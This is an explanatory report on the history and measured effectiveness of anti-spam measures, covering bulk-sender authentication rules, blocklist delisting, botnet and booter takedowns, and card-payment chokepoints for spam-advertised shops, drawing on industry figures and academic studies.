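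Reputation limits spammers who authenticate their own domains, because a new sender has no record and must build one. Google advises new senders to start with a small volume to people who want the mail and to increase it slowly, because a sudden jump can lead to delays or a loss of reputation. Gmail sets quotas for each domain and each IP address. A sender that exceeds one gets a temporary error, and Google tells it to stop for at least 10 minutes and then resume with a single connection. A new domain is cheap, but a spammer has to spend weeks building up its record and then loses it after one large campaign. Spammers can avoid the wait by stealing an account that already has a good record.

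### Rules for bulk senders

Domain owners had been slow to adopt standards that often helped other people's inboxes more than their own business. Adoption was faster when it was mandatory. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and a DMARC policy of "reject", and *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among them rose from about 14 percent to more than 91 percent in eighteen months. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft can't order the world's domain owners to adopt the standards, but they can refuse mail from those who don't.

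In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75 percent, and announces stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. Yahoo introduced its own rules at the same time.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Subdomains count together, so 2,500 messages from a company's main domain and 2,500 from its promotions subdomain reach the limit. One such day makes the status permanent. Bulk senders must meet these conditions:

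- They must set up both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy, although "none" is enough.
- The domain in the "From" line must match the one that passed SPF or DKIM, except in forwarded and mailing-list messages.
- Marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click, and the sender must act on the request within 48 hours.
- The share of messages that users report as spam should stay below 0.1 percent and never reach 0.3 percent.

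For a sender who gets 5,000 messages into inboxes each day, those last figures mean 5 and 15 complaints a day. The complaint limit is the only one of these conditions that directly measures whether people want the mail. A spammer can meet the others with some technical work.

Google introduced the penalties gradually. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported that Google started with temporary errors on a small share of failing mail and planned to begin rejections in April 2024. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025, and mail that fails authentication can now bounce or go to spam. A sender with too many complaints loses access to Google's help with delivery problems, and its mail becomes less likely to reach the inbox.

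Yahoo applies its rules to anyone who sends a "significant volume" of mail and refuses to give a figure, which makes it harder for a spammer to stay just below the threshold. Forged messages also count towards a domain's volume, and Yahoo tells domain owners with a forgery problem to adopt a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject".

Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. These domains must pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. According to its policy page, Microsoft sends failing mail to the junk folder and may reject it if the problem continues. Recipients can't exempt a sender by adding it to their safe contacts. In replies to readers of *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft explained that it left out business accounts because companies often route mail in complicated ways that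 break DMARC. It accepts a DMARC policy of "none" for now, but aims to become stricter without disrupting too much mail.

The rules changed how senders behave. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays figures that Google released in 2024: a 65 percent reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages that year, and 50 percent more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail sells authentication services, so it had reason to publicise these figures. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so 265 billion is about 18 days' worth.

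The effect on spam is much less certain. The number of unauthenticated messages falls both when honest companies correct their settings and when spammers start to authenticate their own domains. Google said Gmail users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Wen attributed the improvement to security features launched over the year and gave most of the credit to new AI models, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the sender rules alone.

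### How a wrongly listed sender gets removed

A sender on a public blocklist usually finds out from an error message that names the list. The sender looks up its IP address on the blocklist's website, fixes the cause, such as an infected computer or a badly configured server, and asks for removal. If Spamhaus detected an infection automatically, a short online form is often enough, though Spamhaus lists the address again if the spam resumes. When Spamhaus' staff have listed an address by hand, they generally expect the internet provider responsible for it to request removal. A household that is assigned an already listed address rarely needs to do anything, because its mail goes out through a provider's server.

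A bad reputation inside one company's system is harder to correct, because there is no public list to consult. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft each decide appeals against their own judgements. Google gives senders tools that show their complaint rate and any authentication failures. It considers requests for help only from bulk senders that meet all its rules, and a sender that has exceeded the complaint limit must first stay below 0.3 percent for seven days in a row. Yahoo has a form for senders whose mail isn't getting through and may adjust their reputation after a review, but it doesn't promise that their mail will reach the inbox. Microsoft has a support team for senders, which may be unable to help those who break Microsoft's rules.

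Sometimes the receiver is at fault. For about 65 hours from the evening of 6 November 2026, Outlook.com and Microsoft's other free email services refused some mail from business domains. According to Heaton's *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (2026), independent tests found that the refusals affected domains without a DMARC record. Microsoft blamed a faulty update to its spam rules and reversed it. Senders got error messages full of technical abbreviations, and the intended recipients got no notice. Heaton advised businesses to resend anything important that had bounced.

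## What did shutting down botnets achieve?

The biggest botnet takedowns cut the world's spam by 15 to 70 percent within days, but it usually came back within weeks or months. Total spam fell steeply after mid-2010 and stayed lower for several years. Takedowns were one of several causes, and much of the drop came before the takedown usually credited with it.

### How a takedown works

A takedown is a coordinated action that disables infrastructure an abuser depends on. For a botnet, that usually means the command servers, which give the infected computers their message templates and addresses. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) describes a service that sent its customers' spam through a botnet called Srizbi. Stern's employer, the email security company IronPort, estimated that the service, at its peak, sent up to 80 billion messages a day from at least 260,000 computers.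 That was about 60 percent of the world's spam.

Without a command server, the infected computers have nothing to send. Investigators can persuade network companies to disconnect the server, get a court order to seize it, or take control of the domain names that the infected computers use to find it. Each is much quicker than cleaning hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners don't know about the infection. But the computers stay infected, so an operator who regains contact with them gets the botnet back.

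Early botnets were fragile because each one depended on a few command servers, sometimes all in the same place. Reactor Mailer had at least 25 servers, enough to survive losing several. But they were all in one data centre and used neighbouring internet addresses, which Stern called a critical error.

### McColo

The data centre belonged to McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), the company hosted the command servers of six major botnets, and its other customers included fake pharmacies and sites with child sexual abuse images. Spamhaus, the blocklist publisher, had been warning about McColo for several years. The company stayed online until the Washington Post investigated it and showed the findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two firms that connected it to the rest of the internet. Both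 withdrew their service, and McColo went offline on 11 November 2008.

Spam fell immediately. Four days later McColo found a reseller that connected it to Telia, a European network. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, but in that time Spamhaus saw the botnets start sending again.

Srizbi also had a fallback. If its infected computers lost contact with their command servers, they used a formula to generate new domain names and tried each one. Anyone who worked out the formula could register the names first, and researchers at the security company FireEye did so for about two weeks. The Register (2008) reported that FireEye then decided it could no longer afford to buy the domains. Srizbi's owners registered the next ones and pointed them at new servers, mostly in Estonia. Some 100,000 infected computers could reach those servers for about 13 hours, until another takedown disconnected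 them. One server in Frankfurt was still working when The Register published its story.

The recovery took about four months. Google (2009), which filtered email for businesses, measured a 70 percent drop in spam when McColo went offline. By January, spam had risen 156 percent since November. If Google measured that rise from the low point, spam was back to about three-quarters of its old level. The security company Marshal8e6 saw a slower recovery. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* quotes the company's estimate that spam had doubled since late November but was still about 40 percent of the September level. Google (2009) found that average volume in the second half of March was back to its level before the takedown.

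Observers disagreed about where the returning spam came from. Stern reported that by early February Srizbi was again sending 60 percent of all spam. Microsoft then added Srizbi to its free malware removal tool for Windows, which cleaned nearly all of the infections within weeks. Stern considered this clean-up the "killing blow" and saw total spam drop to its mid-2007 level.

*Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) found much less sign of a Srizbi revival. Srizbi had sent between 30 and 45 percent of the spam received by a company in Tokyo each month from April to July 2008, but it sent 6 percent in January 2009 and 8 percent in February. Mori and colleagues concluded that spammers had started moving to other botnets after McColo closed. This would also explain how Google could see total spam back to normal in March after Srizbi died in February.

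*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reported that Google's researchers thought spammers were responding to the takedown by building sturdier botnets that sent fewer messages, or by running existing ones below capacity to attract less attention. Spamhaus had predicted that botnet operators who lost their computers would have to infect new ones, which would mean more malicious email and more hacked websites. It also assumed that the takedown had disrupted any police investigations of McColo's customers.

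### Why estimates of the fall differed

Estimates of how far spam fell in November 2008 ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus, which saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60 percent, thought the lowest figures came from places that counted only spam that got past their blocklists. It advised anyone whose delivered spam had fallen by more than 30 percent to start using a blocklist, since a good one should already have been stopping that mail.

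Botnets also sent different amounts of spam to different places. Srizbi accounted for 30 to 45 percent of the spam at the Tokyo company but only 11 to 15 percent at the University of Wisconsin. Mori and colleagues suspected the difference came from how spammers had collected their address lists. Spam also recovered unevenly. By April 2009, it had almost returned to its old level at a small research network, while the Tokyo company was still getting about half as much as at its peak.

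Clayton's study of one British internet provider helps to show how much recipients gained. The provider had about 150,000 customers, both individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. Clayton examined its incoming mail from 6 October to 24 November 2008. Spam dropped sharply after the takedown, while wanted mail stayed fairly steady, at between 1.1 and 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. Spam also varied much less from day to day. The large daily swings before the takedown had suggested that a few big senders were responsible for much of it.

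The provider ran quick checks on incoming mail before passing the rest to a content filter. One check refused messages to addresses that didn't exist. It stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the takedown, but only about 50,000 afterwards. Another check refused mail from blocklisted machines, and the number it stopped fell by a larger percentage than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that disappeared would therefore never have been seen anyway.

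However, the provider applied each of those two checks to only a few of its customers. Across the whole provider, all the checks that need little computing together stopped about 43 percent of spam after the takedown, little different from the 32 to 56 percent they had stopped before. Clayton's figures don't show how much spam reached inboxes. But most of what got past these checks still had to get past the content filter, so a 60 percent fall in spam sent could have removed only a few messages from a typical inbox. The provider benefited more directly, because its machines had far less mail to process.

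### Rustock

The next takedown of similar importance targeted Rustock in March 2011. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) estimates that Rustock had infected about a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day, many advertising counterfeit medicines. In one test, a single infected computer sent 7,500 messages in 45 minutes.

Rustock's operators had spread its command servers across several hosting companies. The infected computers had a built-in list of the servers' numerical addresses, so taking over domain names would not have been enough. Microsoft wanted to disable everything at once, before the operators could move. It sued them without knowing their names, partly on the grounds that their spam misused Microsoft's trademarks. A federal court in Washington State allowed Microsoft to work with the US Marshals Service, and on 16 March they seized servers from five hosting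 companies in seven American cities. The companies that connected those hosts to the internet blocked the servers' addresses.

The operation needed many partners. The drug company Pfizer, FireEye and researchers at the University of Washington gave statements to the court about the harm Rustock did. Dutch police helped dismantle command servers outside the United States, and China's computer emergency team blocked the registration of domains that Rustock might have used to recover.

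eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports that the world's spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion in the following week, according to the security company Symantec. That is a little over a third. IBM's estimate, which appears in ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown*, was similar, at 35 to 40 percent. But spam for March as a whole was down only about 2 percent. Half of the month came before the takedown, and other botnets, especially Bagle, soon began sending more.

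Unlike the companies that disconnected McColo, Microsoft followed the Rustock takedown by working with internet providers around the world to clean the infected computers. ITPro's *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half* reports that the number of internet addresses with a known Rustock infection fell from 1,601,619 in March to 702,860 in June. That left Rustock's operators with much less to recover, although the cleanup was still incomplete.

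### Why spam stayed lower

Spam didn't return to its old level after the Rustock botnet was shut down. According to Krebs on Security (2011), a news site about computer crime, Symantec counted more than 225 billion spam messages a day in July 2010 and between 25 and 50 billion a year later. Cisco's estimate fell from 300 billion to 40 billion over nearly the same period. *Spam levels take a nose dive* (Martin, 2011) reported that spam's share of all email had dropped from 90 percent to 72.9 percent. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone et al., 2016) cites reports from several security companies that spam fluctuated after 2012 but stayed at about the same level.

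The takedown can't explain most of this decline, because most of it had already happened. If Symantec's figures are comparable, spam had fallen from 225 billion messages a day to 52 billion before the Rustock takedown, which then removed another 19 billion. Estimates from Commtouch, another security company, allow for a larger effect, with 150 billion messages a day just before the takedown and 94 billion a year later. But even Commtouch did not attribute the whole drop to the takedown, since Rustock had been sending only about 30 billion a day. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) notes that spam had been declining since May 2010.

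The timing better fits the closure of Spamit, a Russian affiliate programme, in the autumn of 2010. An affiliate programme runs the shop and payments, and pays spammers a commission on sales. Spamit's founder went into hiding after being named as the world's biggest spammer. In January, Krebs on Security (2011) reported that spam had started to fall in early October, shortly after the closure, and that Rustock's output had collapsed. Rustock's operators still had their botnet, but had switched to installing spyware and adware for money. On 25 December Rustock stopped sending spam altogether, and when it resumed 16 days later it sent less than before. Spam researchers at LevelBlue later also attributed the big drop in the autumn of 2010 to Spamit's closure.

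Dutch police also arrested the alleged creator of the Bredolab botnet in October 2010 and took over much of its infrastructure, and the FBI arrested a Russian accused of running Mega-D. FireEye's Alex Lanstein told Krebs on Security that "lasting takedowns can only be achieved by putting criminals in silver bracelets". Better filters reduced what spammers could earn from each message, and pressure on the banks that processed their payments may also explain the later part of the decline.

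Some of the decline was displacement, as the abuse moved to another method, channel or victim. According to CircleID's article, spammers had begun sending smaller, more targeted campaigns, often to infect computers instead of selling anything. Others practised "snowshoe" spamming, in which a sender disguises bulk mail as an ordinary newsletter and spreads it thinly to avoid notice. Some left email for fake accounts on Facebook, Twitter and Pinterest. The fall in the number of messages therefore overstates the fall in harm, because one targeted message that steals a company's passwords can do more damage than a million pill advertisements.

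### Comparing twelve takedowns

A single before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of a takedown because so many things changed at once. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) compared twelve takedowns using ten years of data from a spam trap that had received more than 127 billion messages. The researchers traced the messages to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each provider and week, they calculated "wickedness", the number of addresses that sent spam divided by the number of customers.

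Their model predicted each provider's wickedness mainly from its level the week before, with smaller adjustments for factors such as national income and the provider's position in the internet. They then added a separate term for each week after a takedown, up to six weeks. If these terms are b₀, b₁ and so on, the total change is:

change = e^(b₀ + b₁ + … + b₆) − 1

For McColo, b₀ was about −0.19, which gives a fall of 17.4 percent in the first week. The later terms were positive and brought the total to about 0.37, a rise of 44.6 percent. The table shows six of the twelve takedowns.

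| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Disconnection | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Disconnection | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Disconnection | −21.7% | +113.8% |

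Six of the twelve takedowns reduced wickedness in the first week, but only Bredolab, Rustock and Waledac showed a reduction after six weeks, and Waledac's was only 3.5 percent. Edwards and colleagues concluded that other measures were probably the main reason for the long decline in spam. They also noticed that the two most successful takedowns, Bredolab and Rustock, both involved physically seizing servers.

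Two cases are too few to show that seizure works better than disconnection. Bredolab's result is especially doubtful, because Spamit had closed four weeks earlier and the model could not separate the effects of the two events. The arrest in the Hermes-Carberp case didn't reduce spam, which counts against Lanstein's view that arrests make a takedown last. But one arrest is also weak evidence.

The size of the rebounds is also uncertain. In the model, far more computers were sending spam six weeks after McColo's disconnection than before it, yet Google still saw less spam than usual in January. Edwards and colleagues acknowledged that their single trap might reflect the activity of only a few unsophisticated gangs. Their finding that most reductions were brief is more reliable than any one percentage, because the security companies' counts show the same pattern.

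The effects also varied by region. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, wickedness was down in South America but up in the rest of the world. In the Czech Republic, wickedness nearly doubled after the Bredolab takedown. Edwards and colleagues suggested that operators who lose computers in one region may look for vulnerable ones elsewhere, although their data could not confirm this.

### Grum and later botnets

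Grum shows that a takedown can destroy a botnet without reducing spam for long. In July 2012, FireEye and internet providers in several countries shut down its command servers. Symantec had estimated that Grum sent a third of the world's spam, but SecurityWeek reports that spam immediately fell by only 15 to 20 percent, and that a month later experts saw no noticeable effect on the total. Grum never recovered. Spamhaus found only 150 to 500 of its computers still sending spam each day, with nobody controlling them, and considered it dead. Meanwhile another botnet, Festi, was sending much more, but its growth had begun a few weeks before the takedown, so it was not simply replacing Grum.

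Cisco's *Spam Hits Three Year High Water Mark* credits the Rustock and Grum takedowns with substantially reducing spam, but reports that by early 2014 volume had climbed to its highest level since late 2010.

Botnet operators had meanwhile begun to remove the dependence on command servers that made McColo such a good target. In 2011 Krebs on Security described TDL-4, malicious software that had infected 4.5 million computers. These computers could pass instructions to one another, so the botnet could survive the loss of its command servers.

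Takedowns became more elaborate in response. The Necurs botnet generated new domain names by formula, as Srizbi had. In March 2020, Microsoft and partners in 35 countries predicted more than six million names that Necurs would try over the next 25 months, so that domain registries could block them. FireEye had attempted something similar in 2008 with its own money. In January 2021, police from several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that spread through malicious email, and in April they used the servers to delete its software from infected computers. Deleting the software dealt with the problem that had let Srizbi return, but Emotet was back by November with help from the operators of another botnet.

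*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, three other operations that spread malicious software, after takedowns in late 2015. It used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's products. All three operations had widely distributed servers, and after the takedowns they either moved their activity or carried on as before.

### Takedowns of attack services

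The most detailed recent evidence comes from a different kind of abuse, the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks, often for a few dollars a month, to customers with little technical skill. On 14 December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. British police also set up fake booters that warned visitors they were breaking the law.

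*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with four counts of attacks from July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from decoy machines that attackers try to use in their attacks, one from the network security company Netscout, and one from the totals that booters advertise on their websites. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each series of weekly counts to estimate how far attacks fell below the level expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

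| Count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls after the first seizures were statistically significant, but none lasted more than about six weeks. The second seizures had no clear effect on any of the counts. Even the estimated effect of the first seizures may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four counts also fell significantly in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treated their estimates as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

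The seizures did more damage to individual booters than to the total number of attacks. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. New, smaller booters met the demand, and the two largest booters overall, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. Nine of them had been through the first wave and were quicker to set up a replacement site.

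An earlier operation in December 2018 seized 15 booter domains, and attacks also recovered in about six weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one measure of attack-related traffic fell to about a quarter of its previous level after those seizures. But a stricter test, designed to count only real attacks, found no significant reduction.

Vu and colleagues also describe a cheaper measure whose effect lasted longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. During those six months, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements ended.

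## What happened when card payments were cut off?

In late 2011, a software company's complaints to Visa nearly wiped out the online trade in counterfeit software. Similar complaints cost online pharmacies a lot of money, but most of them found new banks. Some later spammers needed no bank because they demanded cryptocurrency.

Filters, sender checks and botnet takedowns interfere with the delivery of spam, while payment controls interfere with the sale the spammer hopes will follow.

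### One sale, from click to delivery

The spam value chain is the sequence of services used to make money from spam email. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) divides it into three stages. Advertising gets the message to a customer, click support brings the customer to a working website, and realisation collects the payment and delivers the goods.

The researchers followed one sale through all three stages. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet delivered an email advertising Viagra with a picture of tablets and their prices. Clicking the picture opened a website whose domain name someone had registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A server in China translated the name into a numerical address, and a machine in Brazil supplied the page, the storefront of Pharmacy Express.

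Pharmacy Express was a brand of Mailien, an affiliate programme in Russia. Such programmes run the shop, supply website templates and arrange shipping, so the spammer only has to find customers. They typically pay spammers 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

At checkout, the shop sent the buyer to a separate payment site in Turkey, which took the card details and gave an order number. The bank that issued the card then sent the money through the card network to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Azerigazbank was the shop's acquiring bank, meaning it accepted card payments on the shop's behalf. Ten days later the order arrived in a padded envelope from a supplier in Chennai, India.

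Shops like this one usually delivered. Of the 56 orders the researchers completed, 49 arrived. A shop that kept the money and sent nothing would lose repeat customers, and other customers would ask their banks to reverse the charge. A shop with too many reversals could lose its ability to take cards.

### How researchers found the banks

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which of these services would be hardest for spammers to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from companies that fight spam, and others from infected computers that the researchers ran in isolation. A program visited the websites and grouped those that looked alike. Hand-written rules matched the groups to affiliate programmes. The researchers studied only shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software. About 38 percent of the links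 led to such shops, which belonged to just 45 programmes.

A shop's website doesn't name its acquiring bank, so the researchers had to buy things and look at the payment records. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage, one of the study's leaders, recalled that it took at least a year to get the University of California's permission to buy from criminals. Most prepaid cards didn't show which bank had received the money. A supermarket's own card did, but new federal rules led its issuer to stop foreign payments. A graduate student, Chris Kanich, then telephoned card companies until one agreed to create cards on demand and hand over full records.

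Levchenko and colleagues attempted 120 purchases with these cards. The card issuer authorised 76, and 56 went through. Only 13 acquiring banks handled the 76 authorised purchases. Sites in the same programme nearly always used the same bank, so the researchers could estimate each bank's share from how much spam advertised each programme. They found that three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and Azerigazbank alone for more than 60 percent.

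The 95 percent is a share of advertising, not of sales, and it covers only the three kinds of goods. The study left out gambling and pornography, which were also common in spam. The figure also doesn't apply to spam that steals passwords or infects computers, because its senders don't need a shop.

### Why a bank is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a resource that abusers need, that few suppliers provide and that is slow to replace. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, were easy to replace. Nearly 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains came from one Russian registrar, but there were about 900 accredited registrars, and a domain cost less than a dollar in bulk. Web servers were just as easy to replace, since criminals sold access to infected computers for as little as $5 per thousand.

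Banks met all three conditions. Only Visa and Mastercard reached most of spam's Western customers, and few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly accept such risky merchants. Opening an account took days or weeks and required checks by the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor, a company that handles the technical side of card payments. Some processors let merchants share an existing account, but the researchers couldn't find one that would do so in less than five days.

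Losing an account was also expensive. Cardholders can dispute a payment months after making it, and the acquiring bank has to refund them if the merchant has disappeared. Banks and processors therefore commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, according to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a later study by some of the same researchers. A shop that took $1 million a month would have about $600,000 held back at any time if the bank kept the money for 180 days. If the bank closed the account because of illegal sales, the shop could lose all of it. *Priceless* reports that the loss was often more than $1 million. By comparison, a spammer who lost a domain could replace it within minutes for a few dollars.

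Levchenko and colleagues proposed a "financial blacklist" to exploit this difference. American banks that issue cards would refuse certain kinds of online payment to the acquiring banks on the list. The plan wouldn't need help from banks in countries where the sales might be legal, and a few test purchases could update the list faster than a shop could open a new account. The researchers acknowledged the politics would be difficult, but American card issuers had already blocked some payments for online gambling.

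The spammers had few alternatives at the time. The researchers kept buying for another four months. Several large programmes changed banks during that period, but only one of the banks they moved to was new to the study, and it was also in Azerbaijan.

### Complaints to Visa

The industry instead had brand owners complain about one merchant account at a time. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high risk, increased its fines and required any bank taking on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in capital. Brand owners and the card networks had also agreed on a faster complaints procedure after negotiations involving the White House.

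A company made a complaint by buying a counterfeit of its own product and sending the evidence to the card network. The network traced the payment to an acquiring bank and warned it. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the bank could contest the complaint, but otherwise had to stop the sales or face rising fines. No court or police force was involved. The manager of one pharmacy programme wrote on a Russian forum that from November 2011 Visa imposed a $25,000 fine for every domain that sold certain branded drugs. Banks usually passed these fines on to the merchants, and the manager claimed that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars.

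McCoy and colleagues were already making test purchases when the complaints began, so they could observe the effects. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They succeeded 429 times, and the payments went through 30 banks. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account named disappeared within 30 days.

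The researchers then looked at what each programme did after it stopped using an account. The table separates the 48 accounts that had received complaints from the 185 that had not.

| Abandoned account | Next order used the same bank | Next order used a different bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
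| **All, no complaint (185)** | **36%** | **45%** | **18%** |
| Medicines, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| **All, complaint (48)** | **11%** | **69%** | **21%** |

Complaints drove programmes away from their banks. After a complaint, 11 percent of the next orders went through another account at the same bank, compared with 36 percent when there was no complaint. Changing banks hurt a programme, because it probably lost the money its old bank had kept back, as well as any sales it missed while looking for a new one.

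It is much less clear that complaints put programmes out of business. Orders stopped succeeding after 21 percent of the accounts with complaints and 18 percent of those without, a difference of about one account in 48. For medicines, the failure rate was lower after a complaint. Only software shows a large increase, from 18 to 38 percent, and the higher figure is based on just six of 16 accounts.

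The comparison has other weaknesses. The table includes only accounts that had already fallen out of use, and some of those without a known complaint may have closed under other pressure from a bank or card network. Some shops had also learned to recognise the researchers and turn them away, so a failed order didn't always mean that a programme could no longer take cards.

### Why software sellers closed and pharmacies survived

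The software collapse is easier to see in the sellers' messages. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software). A week later the same person reported that all the programmes had closed.

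One large software company caused most of this. It complained about all the programmes at about the same time, then complained again whenever a programme opened a new account. Any bank that accepted a seller of counterfeit software could expect trouble almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to take one. Savage told Krebs on Security that the company also pursued sellers of other firms' products.

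A banking crisis in the same month also disrupted payments for counterfeit software. The nationalisation of the fraud-ridden Bankas Snoras affected Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had been processing these payments, so some programmes would have lost an account even if nobody had complained. But Krajbanka had handled only seven of the researchers' 130 successful software purchases. Latvijas Pasta Banka, which had handled 55, also stopped taking these payments, as did a Russian bank. Most programmes had been using all four banks at once, so they could probably have survived the loss of Krajbanka alone. The crisis may have sped up the collapse, but the complaints explain it better.

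Two programmes survived even this campaign by dropping the complaining company's products and selling other brands. Their banks in Germany kept processing the payments because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of it, and no other software company was pursuing the programmes as hard.

Pharmacies were a harder target. McCoy and colleagues describe the pharmacy business as larger, more sophisticated and more profitable, and the complaints against it as less comprehensive. In November 2011, for example, a pharmacy programme called PharmCash had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. Complaints got both closed within two months, and PharmCash opened a new account at each bank. When complaints got those closed too, it moved to two large Chinese banks. PharmCash lost time and probably money in each round, but it was still selling.

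Neither payment study measured how much spam people received. The main complaints campaign began in November 2011, so it can't have caused the steep fall in spam between mid-2010 and mid-2011. Earlier pressure on banks may have contributed a little. In February 2011, for example, a Latvian bank closed nearly all its accounts for spam-advertised pharmacies, and its parent company said publicly that it had dropped a customer involved in spam.

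### How sellers adapted

Complaints depended on test purchases, so shops tried to avoid selling to investigators. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned new customers to check their details. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence, a bank card or a prescription, or sold only to existing customers. Some refused cards from particular issuers, so the researchers had to find several card companies to work with.

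These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began asking for photo identification in January 2012, an affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Selling only to existing customers also meant losing sales, since an earlier study found that repeat orders made up only about 30 percent of the total. The shops were now the ones doing the filtering, and like spam filters, their screening for test buyers produced false positives.

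Specialists later took over the screening. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes processors that served sellers of counterfeit goods and promised to keep their card payments working. These processors used ordinary fraud checks and shared blacklists of suspected investigators with one another.

Some programmes also spread their risk across several banks. 33Drugs kept accounts at four, which cost more but meant that no single closure could stop its sales. Mailien used one account at a time, so it couldn't take payments whenever that account closed.

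Sellers also lied about what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 about 90 percent of the pharmacies' payments had the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, the pharmacies began to describe themselves as grocers or cosmetics sellers. By mid-2012 nearly 70 percent of recent payments had the wrong code. One programme that sold software took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. These arrangements often did not last, because many banks closed such accounts as soon as they noticed the deception, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

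Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent, hoping the brand owner could then no longer complain of trademark infringement. But many customers didn't know the generic name.

### The move to cryptocurrency

Shops that lost card payments tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal, cash on delivery and Bitcoin, but none was a good substitute. In the comments on the Krebs on Security article, Savage wrote that sales fell to about a tenth of what they had been, because American shoppers wouldn't use unfamiliar payment methods. A shopper who can't use a card can buy from another site.

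Savage named two exceptions. Some customers want a product badly enough to learn a new way to pay, as buyers of opioids do. Others are frightened, such as victims of ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays.

In 2018, spammers made wide use of "sextortion" emails, which threatened to send compromising images of the recipient to friends and family unless the recipient paid in Bitcoin. The threat was false, but some people believed it. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) studied 4.3 million of these emails and found that the campaigns earned at least $1.3 million in 11 months, or about $120,000 a month.

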